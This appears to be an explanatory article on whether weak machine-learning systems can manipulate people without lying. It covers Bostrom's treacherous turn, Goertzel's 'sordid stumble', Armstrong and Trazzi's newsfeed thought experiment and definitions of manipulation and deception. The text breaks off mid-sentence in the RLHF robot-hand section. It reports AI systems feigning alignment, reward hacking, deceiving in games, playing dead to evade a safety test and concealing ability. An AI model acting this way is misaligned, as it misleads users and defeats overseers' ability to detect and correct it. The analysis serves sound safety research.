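# Manipulation without deception in weak machine learning systems, and when misaligned behaviour first appears

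## Background: must an AI be able to lie before it can manipulate?

Manipulation is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's reasoning. Deception, causing someone to hold a false belief, is only one way to manipulate. For example, a countdown timer that hurries a shopper into buying can be accurate. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can manipulate people with or without deception.

Much of the early writing on dangerous AI was about deception, particularly whether an AI with bad aims could hide them from the people who build and test it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that a capable enough AI could, and would have good reason to. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied that faking good values is harder than having them. Other writers later extended his reply, claiming that an AI with bad values would give itself away before it learned to hide them. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong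 and Michaël Trazzi proposed a third view, that a system can learn to steer people without ever starting to lie.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom set out his scenario in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that also appears separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In the scenario, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a far more general system in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world, and it behaves more reassuringly as it becomes more intelligent. The researchers let it out, and disaster follows. In Bostrom's words, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls this switch the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates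 while it is weak, then pursues its own values without warning once it is strong enough.

The explainer *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons why an AI would cooperate at first, both of which stop applying as it becomes more capable. Until it can take what it wants by force, it does better by trading and coordinating with others. Until it can resist its operators, it also does better by seeming friendly, since that gives programmers less cause to shut it down or change its goals.

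This strategic version is demanding because the AI must represent what its overseers will infer from its behaviour, choose behaviour that leads them to infer wrongly, and keep that up for as long as they watch. Together, these abilities make up deceptive competence.

However, Bostrom warned against reading the idea too narrowly, and one of his other cases involves no pretence in its early stages. An AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it is useful and pleasant, because that is the only method available. Later it becomes intelligent enough to find that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the same goal more fully. The definition on the index page *Treacherous Turn*, last edited in December 2024, leaves this case out because it describes an AI that "has been pretending to be aligned", or to share its makers' aims. This narrower reading has probably helped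 to tie the debate to lying.

If, as Bostrom argues, a hostile AI and a well-meaning one would both behave well in the sandbox, good behaviour there does little to tell them apart. Taken to its conclusion, his argument implies that no record of good conduct could rule out hostile behaviour later. An opponent of the argument therefore needs a reason to think that a hostile AI would fail to hide its hostility.

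### Goertzel's objection and the sordid stumble

Goertzel gave such a reason in a blog post of 28 October 2015, *Creating Human-Friendly AGIs and Superintelligences* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broad rather than specialised abilities). People often date its most quoted sentence to 2016 because it appeared again in the journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*.

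Goertzel called his claim the Value Learning Thesis. It concerns a system whose general intelligence grows from below the human level up to it, and which has little computing power beyond what it needs to meet its teachers' requests. He argued that if people teach such a system human values consistently and thoroughly, through real interaction with it, it will very likely come to act on those values genuinely. His reason was that a learner with limited resources finds it simpler to hold the values than to pretend to hold them. He compared this with the observation that "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated", and with people who move into a foreign culture and end up sincerely adopting it.

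Part of the inspiration came from Richard Loosemore, who had attacked the standard disaster scenarios in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. In an online exchange that Goertzel reproduced, Loosemore considered an AI that is told to make people happy and puts them on dopamine drips, while fully understanding that nobody meant this. He said such a system would have gone wrong much earlier and more visibly, for example by writing a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one. Goertzel admitted that he did not fully follow Loosemore's reasoning, but he kept the intuition that such defects show up early.

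Goertzel did not name the view that results from his objection. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) noted this in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* and called the view the "sordid stumble". They defined it as the claim that an AI without human-desirable values will reveal this through its behaviour before it can deceive people into believing otherwise. Goertzel and Armstrong both commented on a draft of the paper, which appeared in December 2017.

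They divide the treacherous turn into stages. At low intelligence the AI does simple, welcome things, and any difference between its values and ours has no effect. At an intermediate level it discovers the difference, realises that people would correct it or shut it down, and successfully pretends to share our values. At a high level it takes control. Goertzel's objection concerns the intermediate stage, where the AI has to fool people who are still cleverer than it is.

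Goertzel's thesis predicts that a system people have taught well will be sincere in its good behaviour. The stumble is a separate prediction, that people will find out if a system has ended up with the wrong values. Someone could accept the thesis and doubt the stumble, because the difficulty of maintaining a web of lies matters only if the system needs one.

Baum and colleagues also quantified the dispute, giving Goertzel's stumble a weight of 0.9 and Bostrom's turn 0.1. They reasoned that the AI of the day could learn to recognise faces but was far from able to outwit people with lies. They expected bad behaviour to appear long enough before skilled deception to leave "plenty of time" to contain it. They then set the probability that containment fails at 0.6 if Bostrom is right and 0.5 if Goertzel is, for a weighted average of 0.51. In their full model, which multiplies this by the chances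 of several other failures, the probability of catastrophe comes to about 25 per cent. Switching entirely to Bostrom's view, with everything else unchanged, would raise it to about 30 per cent. They had low confidence in all of these estimates and offered them mainly as illustration. The question of early detection made little difference in the model, since the speed of AI progress and the strength of other safeguards also affect containment.

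One reply on Bostrom's side does not depend on how hard lying is. Many different tasks reward a system for being more capable in general, but few reward it for having exactly human goals, so capability may come before human goals. *Treacherous Turn* counts this imbalance against the stumble.

### A third position: manipulation from the start

Armstrong and Trazzi had each worked on small models of the treacherous turn, Armstrong in January 2016 and Trazzi in July 2018, before their joint essay of 1 July 2019 questioned the terms of the debate. Bostrom's strategic scenario and the sordid stumble both involve a system that has its own aims and must at some point begin to conceal them. Armstrong and Trazzi considered a much simpler system, such as a newsfeed, that learns from a score which depends on people's reactions. Whatever produces the reaction raises the score, whether or not it helps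 people understand anything. In their view, such a system could manipulate people from early in its training and improve by small steps without anything that amounts to a decision to lie, so there would be no clumsy first lie to catch.

### How a system learns from reward

The third position rests on how training works, which an app that chooses short videos can illustrate. Such an app is called a recommender system, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes these systems as the engine of Facebook and YouTube.

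Each time a viewer finishes or abandons a clip, the app chooses another. Its policy is the rule it uses to make that choice from what it has on record, such as the hour and the clips the viewer has already watched. The policy is learned, not written by hand. It starts out close to arbitrary, and training makes choices that led to high scores more likely.

The score has to be something a computer can measure. The designers may want people to enjoy their evening, but the app cannot measure enjoyment, so they use the number of seconds watched. That number is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want.

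A policy that only repeated its past successes would never find better ones, so the app sometimes explores by playing a clip that its policy does not favour. Suppose one of these clips is a story that breaks off just before the ending, and viewers go on to the next clip to find out what happened. Training then makes the app play such clips more often. The system has learned to use cliffhangers by trial and error, without any concept of suspense.

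Whether training favours the cliffhanger depends on the planning horizon, the number of future steps of reward that count when the system learns to choose an action. In symbols, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_τ

where r₁ is the reward from the present clip, r₂ the reward from the next, and τ the horizon. Say that a complete story holds a viewer for 60 seconds, after which the viewer puts the phone down. The unfinished one holds the viewer for 40 seconds and leads to two more clips of 40 seconds each. With a horizon of one clip, the complete story wins by 60 to 40. With a horizon of three, the unfinished one wins by 120 to 60. A longer horizon gives training a reason to favour clips that change what the viewer does next.

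If the designers did not want an app full of unfinished stories, this is reward hacking, which means earning a high proxy reward in a way the designers did not want. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim that the best strategy for software that maximises clicks is to change users' preferences so that the users become more predictable (quoted in zdgroff, 2021, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*). This is a claim about which behaviour earns the highest score, and experiments are needed to find out whether real recommenders behave this way.

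Chatbots learn partly in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers they rate highly. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings and supplies most of the scores. The proxy reward is approval. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training favours confidence, even if the chatbot has no plan to mislead anyone.

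Goertzel had seen part of this problem. In *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs*, a November 2015 post about the AGI project he was working on, he allowed that a system might pursue crude approximations of its goals, including the goal of pleasing people. But he regarded reward-driven learning as a special case. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015), his review of Bostrom's book, he complained that Bostrom had mistaken the dangers of reward-maximising AI for dangers of AI in general. In his October post, he had dismissed pure reinforcement learning as too inefficient ever to teach a machine human values. Present-day chatbots are not pure reinforcement learners, since they first learn from enormous quantities of text. But approval scores also shape them, and a system that learns from such scores may not meet Goertzel's condition that it be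 thoroughly taught human values.

### What "weak" means

Bostrom's weak AI is one that people can still stop. Goertzel meant a system with less than human intelligence and little computing power to spare. For manipulation, the relevant definition of a weak system is one with little or no ability to model what people believe or to plan around those beliefs, however skilled it is at its task.

A system can therefore be strong at its task and weak in this sense. The video app may choose among millions of clips better than any human editor. But it has only a record of what viewers did and no representation of what they think, so it cannot try to make a viewer believe something false. It can still learn to choose clips that influence viewers, because training selects for results. The face-recognition software that Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy mentioned is also strong at its task and weak in this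 sense, but its score does not depend on people's reactions, so training does not reward it for influencing them as it does the video app.

### Where the three positions part

Armstrong and Trazzi's first disagreement with the sordid stumble view is about what manipulation requires. A strategic treacherous turn needs deceptive competence, and the sordid stumble view assumes that this competence is hard to acquire. Armstrong and Trazzi suggest that a system may need only a score that people's reactions can raise and enough exploration to find out how. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems (2023)* focuses on this kind of case, in which no human explicitly intended the manipulative behaviour, and sets aside campaigns in which people use AI as a tool. Much of the disagreement depends on whether influence without intent counts as manipulation.

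The three views also differ on when misaligned behaviour first appears. Bostrom expects it late, after a long period of good behaviour. On the stumble view, the first visible misbehaviour comes earlier, while the system is still a poor liar. On the third view, misbehaviour may begin almost as soon as training does and grow gradually, so there would be no sharp onset to look for.

Baum and colleagues pointed out that an unskilled deceiver can succeed if nobody is trying hard to catch it, and that a skilled one can fail under close scrutiny. The third position adds a difficulty that their model does not cover. Overseers who look for false statements could miss a system that makes none, and if they judge it by the score it has learned to raise, they will mistake its manipulation for success.

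## What separates manipulation from deception, and what each requires of a system

If a system can manipulate people without saying anything false, its overseers need a way to recognise manipulation other than checking for false statements. Philosophers have proposed several but haven't agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) introduces the problem with an invented example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to persuade her with reasons. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, or let her know that he will sulk. Each tactic could reasonably count as manipulation, but only the exaggeration depends on giving Tonya a false picture of her options.

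Most writers place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes rational persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's ability to reason, for example by giving reasons. Coercion, such as a threat of violence, leaves the person no acceptable alternative. People under coercion usually know what is happening and can still reason about it, whereas manipulation typically interferes with their reasoning.

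### Accounts of manipulation

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their definition fits tricks of wording. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 per cent survive it than when told that 10 per cent die, and the wording can sway them without their noticing. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and someone being guilt-tripped often knows exactly what the other person wants. The philosopher Michael Klenk and others use such counterexamples to argue that manipulation need not be hidden.

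Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it stays on something that matters little to the choice. This account explains how someone can manipulate with accurate statements, since these can still cause excessive fear or guilt. It has more trouble explaining pressure, because if Irving really will sulk, Tonya can give in to him without any mistaken belief or misplaced emotion.

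Some philosophers therefore count pressure short of coercion as another form of manipulation, but that does not explain what pressure and trickery have in common. Noggle's more recent Mistake Account (2025) suggests that both cause mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether pressure always works that way, and someone who gives in to a nag to get some peace may be choosing sensibly.

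*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) points out that Noggle's definition also requires the influence to be intentional. That makes the definition awkward to apply to software. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) gives the example of an automated A/B test, which shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors, measures which one sells more, and keeps that one. A designer who only wanted a good page may end up with one that exploits its visitors. Many people would call that page manipulative, even though exploiting visitors was not the aim of the designer or the test.

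Klenk's own proposal, the indifference account, deals with this case more easily. On his view, manipulators influence people without caring whether their method shows people reasons to do what the manipulator wants. The A/B test selects for sales, and nothing in it checks whether a page sells more by informing visitors or by wearing them down. But the account seems to cover a click-driven system even when its output happens to give people good reasons. It also describes a careless state of mind, and a program that cannot care about anything may not be careless in the relevant sense. One way around this second problem is to attribute the carelessness to the designer, who did too little to prevent manipulative results.

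### Four properties and how to measure them

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger, brought these disputes into machine learning. It describes four properties, or axes, that a definition could draw on (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), but does not settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward during training. Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, which shows whether the system's choices affect its reward through the person's behaviour or state of mind. Drawing the diagram is difficult, partly because a person's preferences and beliefs are hard to separate. An incentive alone is also weak evidence of manipulation, because a system with too little data or training may never act on it. An untrained system with random settings could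 also behave manipulatively by an extraordinary fluke. Researchers need to check more than the reward, since a language model can pick up manipulative habits from the text it learns to imitate.

Intent would separate accidental influence from systematic behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about consciousness. One possible test is to change how the world responds to the system and see whether it adapts. For example, if a chatbot switched to flattery when users stopped responding to guilt, its influence would look less like an accident.

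Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires, and the stricter tests need access to a system's internal model of the world, which is hard to extract from a language model. But a definition that leaves out intent could count accidents as manipulation, since a recommender exploring at random may once play a clip that frightens a viewer into staying. Whether a weak system passes a test for intent depends largely on whether adapting through further training is enough. The video app can pass if it is, but will fail if the finished system has to work out a new approach by itself.

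Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The simplest way to measure it is to ask them, but respondents tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, and they may be wrong about how the system works. Another way is to test how well they can predict what the system will do. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They regard influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. Guilt trips do not fit this division, because the victim may notice the guilt trip, resent it, and still have other acceptable choices. It is also unclear what people have to be unaware of. Users of a recommender may not know its decision rule, how its owners trained it, or even that it is operating.

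A June 2023 draft of the European Union's AI Act prohibited certain "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" but did not define them. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed identifying manipulative techniques by incentive, intent and covertness, and judging intent from behaviour alone. They kept covertness as a useful indicator but acknowledged that guilt trips can be manipulative without being covert.

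Researchers measure harm by comparing how people fare with how they would have fared otherwise. The result depends on what "otherwise" means. For a social media feed, it could mean posts in date order, a random selection, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Comparing users with their earlier selves does not work well, because people change anyway, often for the better. If users would have become more politically polarised without the feed, someone has to decide whether that outcome is the right baseline, and the decision is partly political.

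A definition of manipulation that leaves out harm risks covering nearly all influence, including a program that orders maths exercises to change what pupils believe about maths. Harm is also hard to separate from benefit in some ordinary cases. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people do not bother to opt out. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say it harms people by overriding their deliberation.

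Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, had already offered a definition that leaves intent out. On their account, a language system's communication is manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, and the response has at least one of these causes:

- the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person adopted a faulty mental state;
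- the person was under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not complying.

Benefit can mean a higher reward, which the developers can measure. Requiring a benefit excludes random errors, because training does not reinforce an error that earns the system nothing. Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition is broad enough to include a moving story or a joke that briefly misleads its audience. They preferred to identify all such behaviour and judge separately whether it was wrong. Their definition suits weak systems well because applying it does not require finding a plan inside the system.

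### Deception as one kind of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation does not always create a false belief. Noggle's account supports this view, since a manipulator may produce a faulty belief, as a deceiver does, or a faulty emotion or some other fault. Kenton and colleagues' list of faulty mental states also supports it, since the list includes false beliefs.

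Lying is narrower than deception. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) discusses a formal definition under which a speaker lies by telling someone something the speaker believes is false. This definition does not require the speaker to intend to deceive, or anyone to believe the lie. The usual philosophical idea of lying adds that the speaker wants to be believed.

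People can also deceive with true statements, which is called paltering. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and talks about real recent crashes. If the traveller concludes that the flight is much more dangerous than it is, the speaker has caused a false belief without saying anything false. But suppose the traveller knows the statistics, still believes that flying is safe, and stays at home out of fear. The speaker has said the same things for the same reason but caused no false belief, so the conversation was manipulative in both cases and deceptive only in the first. The transcripts would be identical, so an observer would have to find out what the traveller believed to tell the two cases apart.

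A minority of philosophers think manipulation always involves deception. Robert Goodin argued in 1980 that manipulation is inherently deceptive, and Gabriel and colleagues cite T. M. Scanlon for the view that manipulation may be a special case of deception. If that is right, "manipulation without deception" is a contradiction. Nagging and open emotional blackmail are good evidence against this view, because both are commonly called manipulation and both can work on someone who has no false beliefs about the situation.

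### Intentional and functional definitions of deception

Traditionally, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a version for machines, developed by Francis Rhys Ward with other colleagues, that replaces claims about minds with tests of behaviour. In this version, one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it.

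Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller observes which. It defends or retreats, and an opponent sees this choice and decides whether to attack. Attacking benefits the opponent only if the signaller is weak. The signaller scores 2 for escaping an attack and 1 for taking the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). A weak signaller that retreats will be attacked and score 1. If it defends, the opponent treats it as strong and doesn't attack, so it scores 2, and the signaller's best policy is therefore to defend whatever its type.

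Under the definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true and would act differently if it observed the proposition to be false. When a weak signaller defends, the opponent acts as it would towards a strong one, but would attack if it saw that the signaller was weak. The opponent therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

The test of intention is what the signaller would do if the result it wanted were guaranteed. If the opponent were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and score 3. It defends only to prevent the attack, so it intentionally causes the opponent's decision. It also does not believe that it is strong, and the policy meets every condition for deception.

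These conditions are easier to meet than the word "intentional" suggests. A signaller that always defends acts the same way whether it observes strength or weakness. By the behavioural test, it therefore has no belief about its own strength, so it meets the requirement of not believing the false proposition. It also doesn't need a model of the opponent's mind, because it can learn by trial and error that defending scores better. Sahbane and colleagues trained the signaller with a minimal form of reinforcement learning, and it learned the deceptive policy when they used no safeguard.

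Functional definitions of deception do not require intention. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. Its practical test is whether people would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human. This definition covers cases that seem to involve very different abilities. Meta's program Cicero, playing the board game *Diplomacy* as France, planned with Germany to attack England and then promised to defend England. In another case, AI agents learned to play dead during a safety test designed to eliminate the fastest-replicating variants. Selection could have produced this behaviour without any planning, since variants that did not play dead would not have survived the test.

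Kenton and colleagues adapted their functional definition from the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, who study animal signals. A signal is deceptive if the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is false. Kenton and colleagues also included withholding a signal, because people expect an AI assistant to cooperate with them and not to keep silent when it suits the assistant. White lies count too, even if they benefit the listener.

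Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, also begin with signalling and say that they avoid assumptions about intention. But one of their conditions is that the receiver's belief, which may be true, differs from the signaller's. Applying this condition requires asking what the system believes, a question that functional definitions are supposed to avoid. The condition would be difficult to apply to a video app with no beliefs about the world.

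*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) has the broadest definition of deception, which covers any output that reliably misleads people, even if the cause is an inaccurate model of the world. On this view, a travel assistant that gives out last year's bus times is deceptive. Kenton and colleagues would call the wrong times an error because the assistant gains nothing from them. Their distinction is useful to developers because better data should fix the bus times but would not fix a system whose reward rises when people are misled.

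### Whether "manipulation without deception" is the right name

Armstrong and Trazzi imagine a newsfeed scored by the number of stories that readers label unbiased. It might learn that placing one blatantly biased story among twenty others leads some readers to label the other twenty unbiased. They describe this policy as deceptive and the system's training as training to lie, but they also insist that the system never reaches a moment when it thinks "and now, I shall start lying!"

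Both descriptions can be correct because they rely on different definitions. If the twenty stories are in fact slanted, readers come to believe something false and the newsfeed's score rises as a result, which is deception as both Park and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues define it. It probably also meets the behavioural version of the intentional definition. If readers were certain to label every story unbiased, there would be no reason to include the blatant one, so the newsfeed includes it to obtain those labels. The newsfeed also does not believe that the stories are unbiased, because its choices depend on the labels and not on the stories' actual bias.

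The newsfeed counts as non-deceptive only if intending to deceive requires it to represent what readers believe. "Manipulation without deceptive competence" is therefore a more accurate name for this example. "Manipulation without deception" fits systems that influence people through impulse, fear or fatigue without changing their beliefs, on both functional and intentional definitions of deception. The video app's cliffhangers are an example, since viewers who stay for the ending have not been misled about anything.

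### What each form of influence demands of a system

Armstrong and Trazzi's argument against the sordid stumble depends more on the abilities involved than on what the behaviour is called. The definitions imply the following minimum requirements.

| Form of influence | Model of the world | Model of the listener's beliefs | Plan | Consistent pretence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Yes, to represent the statement as false | Some, to aim at being believed | A short one | Only if questions follow |
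| Deceiving, with intention in the full sense | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the false belief has to last |
| Deceiving, on a functional definition | No | No | No | No |
| Paltering on purpose | Yes, to select true facts that mislead | Yes, to predict what the listener will infer | Yes | Very little, since each statement is true |
| Manipulating | No | No | Only if the definition requires intent | No |
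| Coercing | Some, to know or control the person's options | For a threat, since the person has to believe it | For a threat | Only for a bluff |

"No" means that a system doesn't need the ability, though the ability may still help. For example, a manipulator that can model its audience has more methods and can adjust them to each person. Chen and colleagues list perception, planning and performance as preconditions for deception. That is reasonable for fully intentional deception, but their own functional approach seems to require less.

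Goertzel's remark about a web of lies concerns the last column. A single lie may not require a consistent pretence, and paltering mostly avoids the need for one because a listener who checks each statement will find it true. But deliberate paltering requires a better model of the listener than a simple lie does. A system that learns by trial and error which true statements produce a useful reaction needs neither the pretence nor the better model, and its behaviour belongs in the row for functional deception or the row for manipulation.

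A system can coerce people without threatening them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine could have coercive power over people who depend on it, because it decides which options they see. Hiding results requires control over the list but not an understanding of the user.

Three invented cases show how the requirements apply.

A car dealer uses a chatbot to negotiate prices. The dealer's records show no other offers, but the chatbot tells a customer that a rival buyer has bid more. When the customer asks about the rival, the chatbot invents a name and an appointment, and its later answers are consistent with both. In its written reasoning, it predicts that the customer will raise the offer if the story is convincing. This is lying and deception under both intentional and functional definitions, and it is also manipulation. The chatbot uses all four abilities in the table, and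 checking the dealer's records would expose the lie.

A grocery app learns from past orders when each customer is most likely to buy sweets on impulse, and it shows them sweets at that moment. The prices and descriptions are accurate. The app has a record of purchases but no model of what customers believe. Many customers later regret what they bought. Nobody holds a false belief, so the app has not deceived anyone. It has manipulated them according to Klenk's indifference account and Kenton and colleagues' definition. It has also manipulated them according to Susser and colleagues' idea of hidden influence, unless that idea is taken to require that someone intend the influence. Comparing purchases with what customers say they want to buy might reveal the problem, but checking the app's statements would not.

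The third case is a software version of the plane-crash example. A travel site earns more from train tickets than from flights, and a program chooses which news stories to show beside the search results. It learns from sales alone that reports of real crashes make people switch to trains. It has no representation of fear or of air safety. Some customers come to believe that flying is far more dangerous than it is. This is deception under Park and colleagues' definition and under Kenton and colleagues'. It is not deception under a definition that requires the program to represent the customers' beliefs, and under that definition the program has not paltered on purpose either. Other customers know the statistics but feel frightened anyway. They hold no false belief, so no definition of deception applies to their case. An auditor would find no false statement on the site and no plan to mislead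 in the program. To measure the stories' effect, the auditor would have to show the results with the stories to some customers and without them to others, then compare both the bookings and the beliefs about the risk of flying in the two groups.

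## How training on a proxy reward produces manipulation without a lie

The travel site's program learned from sales alone which news stories made customers switch to trains. Armstrong and Trazzi's newsfeed example shows in more detail how a system could learn such a policy in small steps. They imagine a company that chooses the news for billions of people and, after being accused of manipulating them, pledges to show only unbiased stories. Readers can label any story biased or unbiased, and a machine learning system trains on the labels.

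The label is a proxy reward. The company wants unbiased stories, but the score depends on whether readers call them unbiased, and readers have their own biases. Armstrong and Trazzi expect training to favour stories that appear unbiased very quickly, even in a system with little intelligence.

### The newsfeed's formula

In their formal version, training looks for a policy π that makes this sum as small as possible:

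∑ₕ ∑ⱼ b(π(j, h); θ(h, j)), for every reader h in H and every day j from t to t + τ

The symbols have the following meanings.

- H is the set of people who use the newsfeed, and h is any one of them.
- t is today, and j is any day that the sum covers.
- τ is the planning horizon. The sum covers today and the next τ days, so with τ = 30 about a month of labels counts.
- π(j, h) is the story that the policy picks for reader h on day j, out of those published that day.
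- θ(h, j) is a set of numbers that represents reader h's beliefs on day j.
- b is the bias score, which is higher the more biased a reader with those beliefs finds the story.

The system has today's stories but must predict later ones, so training minimises the expected value of the sum, which is its average over the stories that might come out.

The formula has no term for how biased a story really is. It does include the reader's beliefs, which are indexed by day because they can change, including in response to that day's story. A policy can therefore lower the sum by showing people stories that already suit their beliefs, or by shifting their beliefs so that later stories seem less biased.

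Real recommender systems have a similar structure. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning is usually rewarded for total clicks or other engagement, and each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. If a recommendation changes the user, later clicks, and therefore later rewards, reflect that change.

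### From one easy reader to every reader

Armstrong and Trazzi describe four steps by which the newsfeed could become more manipulative.

In step 1, the system tries many stories on many people and finds pairings that get a low bias score. Some readers are easy to satisfy, perhaps because they have strong, familiar political prejudices and consider any story that agrees with them fair. Armstrong and Trazzi call the belief states of such readers Θ_easy. At this stage, the system only matches stories to people already in one of these states.

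In step 2, training picks up a pattern over time. After certain stories, a reader's beliefs are very different from the day before, and the reader's labels change with them.

Step 3 combines these two discoveries. The system learns to show belief-shifting stories to particular types of reader, which moves them towards an easy state. This may raise the bias score at first, because readers may label a story that shifts their beliefs as biased. Carroll and colleagues give a numerical example of accepting a worse result at first for better results later, though their system maximises a reward instead of minimising a bias score. The system can either expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first exposure earns a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure earns +100. Over three steps the total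 is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest total reward always exposes him.

An obvious fix is to score everything by Bob's initial beliefs, which removes the reason to convert him. But if Bob started out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under this rule is to keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

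In step 4, the system generalises from separate tricks for separate people to one strategy that adjusts to the reader. It can show each of two people with opposite politics a blatantly biased story among ordinary ones, changing only which biased story it picks, since they find different things outrageous.

This is a thought experiment, and its later steps require more of the system than its earlier ones. Armstrong and Trazzi assume that, with enough users and enough time, the system can estimate any reader's beliefs accurately. A recommender might do this with a summary of past labels that predicts future ones, without representing anyone as holding a view. Still, a system that can predict how each reader will respond to each story has something close to a model of its audience. The argument therefore applies more clearly to weak systems at steps 1 and 2 than at step 4. Armstrong and Trazzi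 also assume that each extension of the strategy lowers the bias score enough for training to keep it. Even if they are right, a test world with simulated readers might expose the policy.

The essay adds a case in which the same process hides a system's ability. An AI secretly writes news summaries until whistleblowers reveal that no human helped write them. Readers feel tricked and give angry feedback. Training then favours summaries that are obviously machine-written, because readers don't feel tricked by these and rate them higher. The writing gets clumsier, and anyone who judges the system by it will underestimate what the system can do, even though there was no plan to appear weak. The concealment is mild, because the clumsy style correctly shows that a machine wrote the summary and misleads readers only about how well the machine can write. Training might instead destroy the ability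 to write well, in which case the clumsy style would not be hiding any ability.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A newsfeed sends each reader twenty stories at a time and can choose between two kinds of feed.

The plain feed has twenty ordinary stories. Readers label each one unbiased with probability 0.60, so the expected number of unbiased labels is 20 × 0.60 = 12.

The contrast feed opens with one blatantly biased story, which readers label unbiased with probability 0.05. The nineteen ordinary stories that follow look less biased by comparison, and readers label each of them unbiased with probability 0.80. The expected number of stories labelled unbiased is 0.05 + 19 × 0.80 = 15.25.

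A very simple learner can learn the difference. It stores two numbers, the average count of unbiased labels for each kind of feed, and has no representation of bias, beliefs or readers. Most of the time it sends the feed with the higher average, and occasionally it sends the other one to keep both averages up to date. If readers' labels are independent, ten feeds of each kind are enough to put the contrast feed ahead with a probability above 99.9 per cent. From then on the learner mostly sends the contrast feed.

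A learner that receives its reward story by story would not place the blatant story first. If only the label on the present story counts, the blatant story earns 0.05 and the alternative earns 0.60, so the learner always chooses the alternative. Placing the blatant story first lowers the present label by 0.55 and raises the label on each later story by 0.20, so the learner has to count at least three later stories for the gain to exceed the loss.

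Every story in both feeds may be true. The blatant story could be an accurate but very selective report. The nineteen ordinary stories could be identical in both feeds, so a fact-checker would find nothing in them to explain the rise from 0.60 to 0.80.

The averages also can't show whether readers now judge better or worse. The contrast makes their labels more accurate if the ordinary stories are fair and readers used to be too suspicious, but less accurate if the stories are slanted. The learner stores the same two numbers and sends the same feed in both cases, which is the kind of indifference that Klenk regards as the distinguishing feature of manipulation.

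### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

By 2017, a real system without much more understanding of people had already fooled its judges. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used RLHF to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games. The policy began by acting at random. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked closer to the goal. A second network, the reward model, learned to give every moment of a clip a number, so that the clip people preferred would tend to have the higher total. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the model's prediction is

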